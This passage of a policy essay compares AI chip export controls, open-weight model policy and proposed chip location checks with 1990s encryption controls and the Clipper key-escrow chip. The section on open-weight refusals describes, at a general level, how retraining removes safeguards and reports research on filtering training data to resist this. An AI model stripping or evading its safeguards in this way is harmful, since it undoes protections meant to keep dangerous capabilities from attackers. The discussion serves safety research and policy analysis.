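| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
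| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General | 177 days |

Part of the variation comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the lag behind the best unreleased models is probably longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that the private results may exaggerate the gap, because outside companies sometimes run the Chinese models badly.

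It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's July figure was shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025, but Barry's later estimate is back at six to seven months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap that nearly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new approach and the others then work out what it did. By their count, open models have caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. That pattern is based on only three eras, so it could easily break.

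### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

K3's launch on 16 July 2026 alarmed Washington. Amodei wrote that some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the administration also weighed sanctions on Chinese developers it suspected of distilling American models. A ban on use would have been the opposite of the 1990s export controls, which kept American encryption products from foreigners but left Americans free to use any encryption they liked.

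Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, answered on 24 July with Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. Without mentioning China, the letter argued that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. The signatories accepted that nobody can recall published weights, but wanted the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as an ordinary technique and asked for narrow laws against unlawful distillation.

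Anthropic did not, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of his main worries, because an authoritarian government could still train a powerful model in secret and give it only to its own army, and criminals would ignore the ban. He proposed tighter limits on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

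Amodei's case against the ban is convincing, since the ban would bind the people least likely to misuse the models. His own proposals have a similar weakness, because the United States can't make a Chinese developer submit a model for testing before release. He concedes that testing would have to be global and need China's agreement.

The two sides disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter compares open weights to open-source software, in which many readers can find and repair flaws. The comparison only partly holds for AI, because outsiders can test a downloaded model and improve their own copy, but an attacker can keep using the old version or strip out the safeguards. Amodei thinks broad access could well favour attackers, particularly in biology, and wants the question settled by testing each model.

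Both sides have a financial interest. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and tighter limits on China would reduce its sales. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from weaker competition.

### What a delay of months is worth

Some of the lag would exist without any control, so its length doesn't measure what a control achieves. Suppose the government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more capable model by Raschka's measure, had already been free to download for almost a month. Foreign availability would have defeated the control, much as it defeated the limits on encryption. In April, by contrast, no open-weight model could do what Mythos Preview could, so by restricting access Anthropic kept those abilities from most attackers for several months.

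Security teams benefit most from such a delay, if they use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But attackers can still exploit a flaw until the repair reaches users. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked out its attacks from repairs that the developers had written but not yet delivered to users. A few months may be plenty of time for a browser that updates itself but far too little for a hospital with old equipment.

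A temporary advantage can give an intelligence agency lasting benefits. Each extra month of weak foreign encryption let the NSA read more messages, and it could keep what it learned after its targets switched to stronger encryption. A military with a better AI model could benefit similarly if it used the model before its rivals caught up. The company that owns the leading model can charge higher prices and face less competition during that time, whether or not the public is any safer.

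Defenders outside the selected group have to wait for tools that others already have. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

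## Chips as a point of control that encryption lacked

A developer that knows the methods behind a leading AI model still needs thousands of specialised chips to train one. Encryption software in the 1990s, such as PGP, ran on ordinary personal computers that shops sold by the million, so the government had no equipment it could withhold.

Encryption once depended on special hardware too. Before computers were common, governments that wanted to keep their cables secret bought cipher machines, often from the Swiss company Crypto AG. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company, and for decades it sold machines with weakened ciphers to governments whose messages the two agencies wanted to read. Owning the supplier became much less useful once any office computer could run a strong cipher.

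*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that AI has a hardware chokepoint. It cites the US government's failure to restrict RSA in the 1970s as an example of how hard it is to control an algorithm. By contrast, chips are physical objects, and governments can influence who gets the best ones because so few companies can make them.

### From lithography machine to data centre

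An AI chip is a piece of silicon carrying tens of billions of tiny switches. A chip factory builds the switches in layers and prints each layer's pattern with light, a step called lithography. Finer patterns fit more switches on a chip and let it do more calculations with the same electricity. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. ASML took decades to develop these machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to sell one to China.

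TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses these machines to make most of the world's best AI chips, which other companies design. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Data centre operators then wire thousands of finished chips together. The market shares and the count of data centres below come from Sastry and colleagues.

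| Step | Main suppliers | How few |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | One |
| Making advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | TSMC had about 90% of the contract market in 2020 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Three, with Chinese production growing |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (United States), Huawei (China) | Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors |
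| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other large operators | About 140 sites of more than 100 megawatts in 2023 |

Chip design has become less concentrated since Sastry and colleagues wrote. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs on the company's own chips, was the largest AI data centre in the world for a time in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Amazon and Google still rely on TSMC to make the chips they design.

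Few of the bottlenecks in chip production are in the United States. The US government regulates them by claiming authority over foreign products made with American technology, and by persuading allies to adopt similar limits. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that a Senate bill would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. In the 1990s Washington had much less control over foreign encryption, because a German company, for example, could write its own without American tools.

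Chinese chipmakers work around their lack of EUV machines by printing each layer several times with older ones, which costs more and spoils more chips. Epoch AI describes Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, as stuck with manufacturing processes several years old. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip built that way is not due until 2030.

### Training a model and running one

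Suppose a developer wants to use 10²⁶ operations to train a model, on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That rate is about 40 per cent of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a standard unit.

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A single chip would need almost 8,000 years, and 30,000 chips about 96 days. With servers and cooling, 30,000 H100s draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a town.

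Running the finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Kimi K3, for example, fits in the memory of eighteen chips, so the training run above uses about 1,700 times as many. Many useful models fit on one gaming card. Sastry and colleagues accept that officials would struggle to find individual copies because each needs so little computing power.

Chip controls therefore can't stop a ransomware gang from using a model that somebody else has trained and published. They also can't do much about a group that removes a model's safeguards with a little extra training or builds a small specialised model for biology. Nor do the controls depend on which model a chip runs. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform to spread.

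Running a model for hundreds of millions of people takes enormous numbers of chips. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that as AI improves, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers in parallel, and more AI workers across its economy and armed forces. A shortage of chips could therefore hold back a rival even if its best model were as good as anyone's.

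### American chip controls since October 2022

The first broad rule, in October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that reached both of two thresholds. One was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for transferring data to and from other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections and a processor nearly as fast. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

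In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using connection speed to decide which chips to restrict, which extended the controls to the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a much slower processor but a large memory that made it good for running models. U.S. officials blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and let them resume that summer. In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is more powerful than both the H800 and the H20.

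The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warned that Chinese factories could not match the computing power of three million H200 chips before 2028 or 2029. But *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying them, to push demand towards Chinese chips. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China.

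In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close the biggest legal gap, Chinese companies renting chips abroad, with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Chips going to American companies in those countries are exempt if the sender reports the shipment.

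According to Morrison Foerster, the limit on renting is a combined score of 12 million at one data centre or a group of linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, these would take more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore rules out training a very large model but leaves plenty of capacity for running one.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until February 2027 to obtain a licence, but customers have already reacted. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

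### Testing the four properties

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Large amounts of it are easy to detect, its owners can stop others from using it, officials can count it, and only a few companies make the chips. Evidence from the following two years supports all four reasons, but each has limits.

Detection works best for big sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite photographs of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power the computers in each building could use. The estimates are based on the size and number of the cooling units, which limit how much heat a building can shed. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of equipment. Water vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans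 suggested that some were already running.

Combining the photographs with figures for Huawei's sales gave an estimate of 113,000 chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. So outsiders can find a large AI data centre, but can estimate its computing power only to within about a factor of two.

US officials also can't see how the chips are being used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs information about data centres' customers to learn how China uses its computing. The November rule makes overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies identify their end users, but it doesn't give officials this information about data centres inside China.

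The evidence is least favourable to the controls on exclusion. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, but a government first has to keep the chip out of the wrong hands. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power used by working equipment at that site, one of Huawei's largest data centres, at 170 megawatts. If both figures are right, the restricted Nvidia chips in China use nearly nine times as much power as the site.

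In the best-known investigation, US authorities are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed supplies computing to Chinese firms from data centres in South East Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024, but Nvidia kept selling to the company until June 2025, according to ABC News. Trump later suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

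Smuggling chips is still very different from smuggling encryption software, because chips can't be copied the way software can. One copy of PGP that left the country could supply everyone in the world who wanted it, while a smuggled H100 supplies only one buyer, and bringing in another means taking the same risk again. A chip control that leaks badly can therefore still reduce how much computing power the other side has, whereas a control on software fails almost completely with the first leak.

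A single chip's computing power is fairly easy to count, because its speed is on its specification sheet, but a country's total is much harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the large AI systems in the paper's data, and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the ratio at seven to one, and Parrack at nine to one. These estimates are from different dates and don't all count the same things. All three show a large American lead, which is enough information to guide general policy but not to verify a treaty.

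The small number of suppliers has been the most durable of the four properties. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated in September that Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia. Memory is a serious bottleneck: Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as all Chinese factories supply to it, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

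Buyers elsewhere also cannot easily switch to Chinese chips the way European banks switched to Brokat's encryption in the 1990s. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds what it can make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Huawei has to manufacture each chip it sells, so it cannot supply new customers by copying a program, as Brokat could.

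### Whether the controls have slowed China

Cottier and Bye found that Horinger had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They attributed Huawei's weakness to export controls, since China has plenty of electricity.

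Seven per cent is still a lot of computing. If Huawei's chips were as productive as the H100s in the earlier example, Horinger could complete 10²⁶ operations in 36 days, against about two and a half days for Colossus 2. It would take longer in practice, partly because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, as Epoch AI notes. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. A shortage of chips doesn't prevent China from training models of this size, but it limits how many experiments Chinese developers can run first, how much larger a model they can attempt, and how many people can use the result.

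Amodei thinks chip controls are the most direct way to keep authoritarian governments from building the most powerful models. In the July 2026 statement Anthropic published, he argues that larger training runs produce better models, and that China can't overtake the United States without American chips because it can't make enough of its own for the largest runs. He wants a crackdown on what he calls "rampant smuggling". He adds that a shortage of chips slows the development of models that aren't subject to American safety laws.

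Graylin and Rosenwasser call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They write that after more than three years of tightening, the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed, and Chinese developers were at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. They think denying China chips may have sped this up by forcing it to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry and give its models away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

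The OpenRouter figure is weak evidence against Amodei, because his main fear is a powerful model that the Chinese army uses in secret, and such a model would have no market share. The figure is better evidence that the controls haven't protected American companies from competition. Similarly, Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that the controls impose costs and delays, especially on chipmaking, but says they can no longer decide which country leads.

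A rough calculation shows how a large shortage of chips can produce a small lag. Epoch AI's estimates, described earlier, have training compute growing about fivefold a year and better methods cutting the compute needed about sixfold. Together they make the leaders' effective computing grow about thirtyfold a year. A follower with the same methods but only 1/R of the computing would then reach the leaders' present level after this many years:

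lag = ln R ÷ ln 30

If R is 7, the lag is about seven months, close to the six to nine months that Freedom Frequency reports for Chinese developers. If R is 14, the lag is about nine months, so halving China's supply of chips would set it back by less than three months. The calculation assumes that both sides' computing grows at the same rate, that the follower learns new methods immediately, and that each side puts the same share of its chips into its largest model. None of these assumptions is quite true, but the calculation suggests that chips can matter as much as Amodei believes and still leave a gap as small as the one Graylin and Rosenwasser describe.

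Neither side can observe what would have happened without the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser compare the gap before and after, but distillation, better methods and Chinese investment also changed it during those years. The gap might have closed completely without the controls. Their suggestion that the controls pushed China towards self-sufficiency has the same problem, because Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022.

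Amodei has to assume that Chinese developers would have bought many more chips if they could. But they have less money than their American rivals. Brookings reports that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Beijing has also discouraged H200 purchases, so part of China's shortage is by choice.

The most useful evidence comes from Chinese companies' behaviour. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran mostly on Western hardware. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. The trouble smugglers take to obtain these chips also suggests that the chips make a difference. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers and raised their costs, but nobody has shown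 how many months they have lost.

### The computer limits of the 1990s

While officials argued over key lengths, they also limited exports of fast computers, which they worried foreign governments would use to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations a second, and from 1996 they set different limits for different groups of countries. The table gives the limit for sales to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. The limit for civilian buyers was higher at first.

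| Limit set or announced | Millions of theoretical operations a second |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in six years, mostly because ordinary machines kept exceeding it. In 1999 Apple's desktop Power Mac G4 was fast enough to fall under the restrictions, and Apple ran an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. Buyers could also link cheap computers into a cluster as fast as a restricted machine. American companies complained, as the encryption industry had, that the rules stopped them from selling products that foreign buyers could easily get elsewhere.

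Some of this has already happened again with AI chips. Once the October 2023 rule dropped the condition on connections between chips, the performance limit of 4,800 caught Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. Nvidia then brought out a slightly slower version for China. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by clustering them, linking as many as 15,488 with optical cables. But Huawei has to build its clusters from its own limited output, whereas people in the 1990s could use machines that shops sold everywhere.

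Any fixed limit will become outdated quickly. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measures only newly sold chips and finds growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The November 2026 limit of 12 million equals about 760 H100s, but only about 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s. If officials never raise it, a few racks in an ordinary office will eventually reach it.

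Whether raising a limit counts as failure depends on what the limit is for. Designing a nuclear weapon takes a certain amount of computing, and once ordinary computers could supply it, the old limits became useless. Amodei's first aim is to keep China behind the United States. Officials can raise the limit every year and still serve that aim, as long as the best chips stay above it and most of those chips stay out of China.

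The same rising limit would not keep people from gaining a particular dangerous ability, such as building working attacks on a browser, because the ability stays the same while the chips that officials allow get faster and training gets cheaper. For that purpose, chip limits are likely to become obsolete, as the old computer limits did. Controls on lithography machines may last longer, because no ordinary product is about to overtake an EUV machine the way the Power Mac overtook the limits of 1999.

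## Mandated safety mechanisms and the record of key escrow

A government can also allow a product to be sold but require its maker to build in certain features. The Clipper Chip was one such attempt, offering telephone users strong encryption that police could decrypt. Opponents now cite it against proposals to require that chips report their location and that companies be able to switch off AI models. Some objections to key escrow apply well to these proposals, but others depended on the fact that encryption exists to keep information secret.

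### How Clipper gave the government access

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls and connected between a telephone and its handset. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative built around a chip, and AT&T agreed to use it in return for large government orders. The new devices cost more than $1,000 each, and no other company ever made a full product around the chip.

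The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was strong, with 80-bit keys that had about 17 million times as many possible values as 56-bit keys. Government access relied on a separate secret number inside each chip, called the unit key. The government split each unit key into two parts, neither of which revealed anything about the key on its own, and gave one part to each of two agencies. To rebuild the key, an official compared the parts bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed, so 1011 and 1101 gave 0110.

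A call then went as follows:

1. The two telephones agreed on a session key, a fresh secret for that call only.
2. Each chip encrypted the session key with its own unit key. It packed the result into an access field, together with its serial number and a short check value, and encrypted the whole field with a key that all the chips shared.
3. The chips exchanged fields. Neither would decrypt the call until it had received a field that passed its check.
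4. Police who had recorded the call opened the field with the shared key and read the serial number. The two agencies supplied their parts of the unit key, which unlocked the session key and then the call.

In 1994 Blaze, who worked at AT&T's research laboratories, experimented with a related device that the NSA had lent him. He found that the check in the third step was too weak. A user could send a field that passed the check but was useless to the police, and still use the strong cipher. NIST, the federal standards agency, replied that government researchers had always accepted this possibility for anyone willing to take "substantial time and trouble". This was a reasonable answer for ordinary callers, but not for the people the police mostly wanted to listen to, who would be willing to take that trouble.

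Blaze doesn't think his discovery caused Clipper to fail. He argues that escrow would have failed anyway, because somebody had to guard a growing database of keys, and because Clipper needed special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free.

### Five objections to key escrow

After Clipper failed, officials looked for other ways to get copies of keys. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists responded with *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). Most of them worked together again on a sequel, *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), after the FBI and the British prime minister revived the idea. The sequel covers exceptional access in general, meaning any mandated way for a government to read encrypted data without the user's help. Both reports combine several arguments,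 some of which apply to AI more than others.

A key escrow mandate weakens the encryption it is supposed to leave secure. Encryption should have a single way in, which the user controls, and escrow adds another that officials can use without telling the user. A well-designed telephone system also destroys each session key when the call ends, so a thief who breaks in later can't decrypt earlier calls. Escrow removes that protection because it forces somebody to keep the old keys.

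Stored keys are also worth stealing, because someone who breaks into an escrow agent may get the secrets of everyone whose keys it holds. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues gave the example of Google, where Chinese agents had hacked a database of people under government surveillance. In 2024 American officials disclosed a similar breach, in which hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information that the police had requested under court orders.

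Complexity makes such failures more likely. Commerce Department rules required escrow agents to provide keys within two hours, at any time of day. In that time, an agent would have to check the officer's identity, the court order and the target, and the United States had more than 17,000 police organisations that might request keys. Abelson and colleagues noted in 1997 that most escrow designs had turned out to be flawed, including those from the NSA, which they thought might be the most advanced cryptographic organisation in the world.

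Criminals could also avoid any encryption that the government had announced it could decrypt. More than 800 encryption products were on sale worldwide by 1997.

The last objection is that if the US government can demand access, so can China's, and foreign customers have reason to avoid a product that is open to either government. The 2015 report suggested that this might be the greatest obstacle.

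The table applies these objections to mechanisms that governments might require for AI. Chips have two columns because reporting a chip's location and shutting it off raise very different risks.

| Objection | Refusals trained into open-weight models | Location checks in chips | Remote shut-off in chips | Duty to be able to shut down a hosted model | Testing or approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
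| Weakens the protected thing | No | Slightly | Yes | Slightly | No |
| Creates a store worth attacking | No | Partly: records of where chips are | Yes: the power to disable them | Partly: control of the switch | Partly: test results, and weights if the tester holds a copy |
| Adds risky complexity | Little | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Users can turn to substitutes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, unless other countries join |
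| Loses trust abroad | Little | Partly | Yes | Yes | Little |

Much of the difference comes from what happens when a mechanism fails. A broken escrow system exposes private messages that would have been safe without it. When a model's refusals or a chip's location check fail, the public is usually about as badly off as it would have been without the mandate, apart from the money spent and any false confidence. The first three objections are therefore strongest against remote shut-off, because a hacker who took control of the mechanism could do damage that was impossible before.

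### Refusals in open-weight models

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon. With a closed model, the company can also screen questions and answers, and close suspicious accounts. Those defences run on the company's servers, so people who download an open-weight model get only the refusals, which they can remove by retraining the model.

Jeremy Howard built a legal argument on this in June 2024, in *Politicians can’t change math*. His target was SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models. As Howard read it, developers would have to swear, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability even if someone changed up to a quarter of its weights. His argument runs:

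1. Releasing a model means giving people a set of numbers, and nobody can stop them from changing the numbers.
2. Changing the numbers changes what the model does. In practice, altering fewer than one in a thousand can transform its behaviour.
3. So no developer can give an assurance about every altered version.
4. A law that demands this assurance therefore bans open release, whatever its sponsors intend.

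He compared it to making a microwave manufacturer promise that an oven would do no harm after a stranger had rebuilt a quarter of it. He would accept laws that punished harmful uses of AI or held developers responsible for unaltered models.

The argument works against the demand for a guarantee. By August 2024, however, California's legislators had softened the bill, dropping the perjury clause and asking for "reasonable care", and the governor vetoed it the following month. The third step proves much less against a duty of reasonable care, because a developer can gather evidence about altered versions without knowing all of them. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that even this copy fell short of o3, a closed model the company already sold. Experiments are needed to find out how dangerous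 an altered model can become, and at what cost, even though Howard calls his point mathematics.

Recent research tries to make safeguards harder to undo by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so that an altered model has less to reveal. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They still resisted learning the removed material well after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. But they could use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool.

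That further training took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations by the usual estimate, less than a third of what it takes to train Andrej Karpathy's $100 chatbot. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can stop a casual attempt, but not how well it would work against a well-funded laboratory.

Filtering also depends on finding nearly all the dangerous text. Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They steered what a model learned about a chosen subject into a reserved group of weights, which they could then delete. When they removed biology this way from a small model trained on Wikipedia, recovering the knowledge took seven times as many steps of retraining as when a standard method had suppressed it after training. Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights mentions more recent work with the research company AE Studio on "modular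 training strategies" as a promising way to make open models safer.

Similar claims have failed before. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested earlier safeguards that their inventors had presented as durable, and found that modest changes to the tests made the safeguards look much weaker. The safeguards on leading open models remain poor, as the tests of GLM-5.3 showed.

A legislator could reasonably require developers to leave some knowledge of biological weapons out of open models, since most users would never miss it. Hacking knowledge would likely be harder to leave out, because a model needs much the same understanding of code to repair a flaw as to exploit it. Neither requirement would apply to foreign open-weight models.

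### Location checks in chips

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is meant to detect AI chip smuggling. A House committee approved a version in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated the federal cost at about $12 million through 2031, not counting what chip companies would pay. By July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) was reporting that senators planned to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiations were continuing in mid-November, and a final text was due in December.

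In June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a detailed version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible mechanisms and a year to issue a final rule. After that, every covered chip exported would need a reliable way to show whether it had been illegally diverted. Commerce could accept regular inspections, certificates from an American company that kept control of the chips, or an electronic location check. The requirement would not apply to chips inside the United States or to those not designed or marketed for AI data centres.

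The electronic check, which its supporters call ping-based verification, relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the round trip takes time t and signals travel at speed v, the chip can be no further away than

d = v × t ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 0.8 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal has covered at most 160 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 80 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. The system has to prevent a different machine near the server from answering in the chip's name, so each chip needs a secret key that its owner can't extract.

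Nvidia responded to such proposals in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It presents Clipper as a hard lesson for the security profession, arguing that the system had a central weakness and that its existence alone destroyed users' confidence.

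The post is persuasive about remote shut-off, because Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners and air traffic systems, and a stolen code that disabled them could kill people. But it says very little about location checks, the measure the bill's sponsors want. Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or a mechanism that stops a chip working outside a set area.

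The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, replied to Nvidia directly in *The Chip Security Act*, which points out that Clipper was designed to let officials read people's messages, while a location check decrypts nothing and can't reveal what a chip is computing. The check would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, could arrive as a software update, and would leave the chip running normally wherever it was. Outsiders could also examine the software, which they couldn't do with Clipper's secret cipher.

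The reply is right about the main difference, but it oversells the bill in three places. It says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the June text only does not require them, and it leaves Commerce's other powers intact. It says location data would stay with companies unless something went wrong, but the same text would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. It also describes the software as under the owner's control. Smugglers own their chips too, so a check that an owner can switch off works only if a missing response is treated as suspicious. The June text allows for this, since Commerce could require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be.

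The most careful assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It concludes that location checks are affordable, though not cheap, and would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns of serious shortcomings that the debate has neglected. The report favours a central system, with an independent body running the servers and inspectors following up suspicious results. Such a system is easier to manage, but it revives the second objection to escrow, because any intelligence service would want a list of where the world's best chips are. The objection is weaker here, since stealing the list would not let the thief read what the chips were computing.

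A simpler problem with inspections is that a company that expects one can arrange for the right chips to be there. Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced.

Industry has also questioned whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing,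 and Nvidia did not answer questions about his account.

Some evidence supports Nvidia's warning about trust. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned the company's executives over suspected tracking features in the H20 chip shortly before Nvidia published its post. A proposal to require such features was enough to prompt the summons. Huawei chips are in short supply, so customers who doubt Nvidia have few alternatives for now, but they could leave once another company can supply them.

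### A duty to be able to shut a model down

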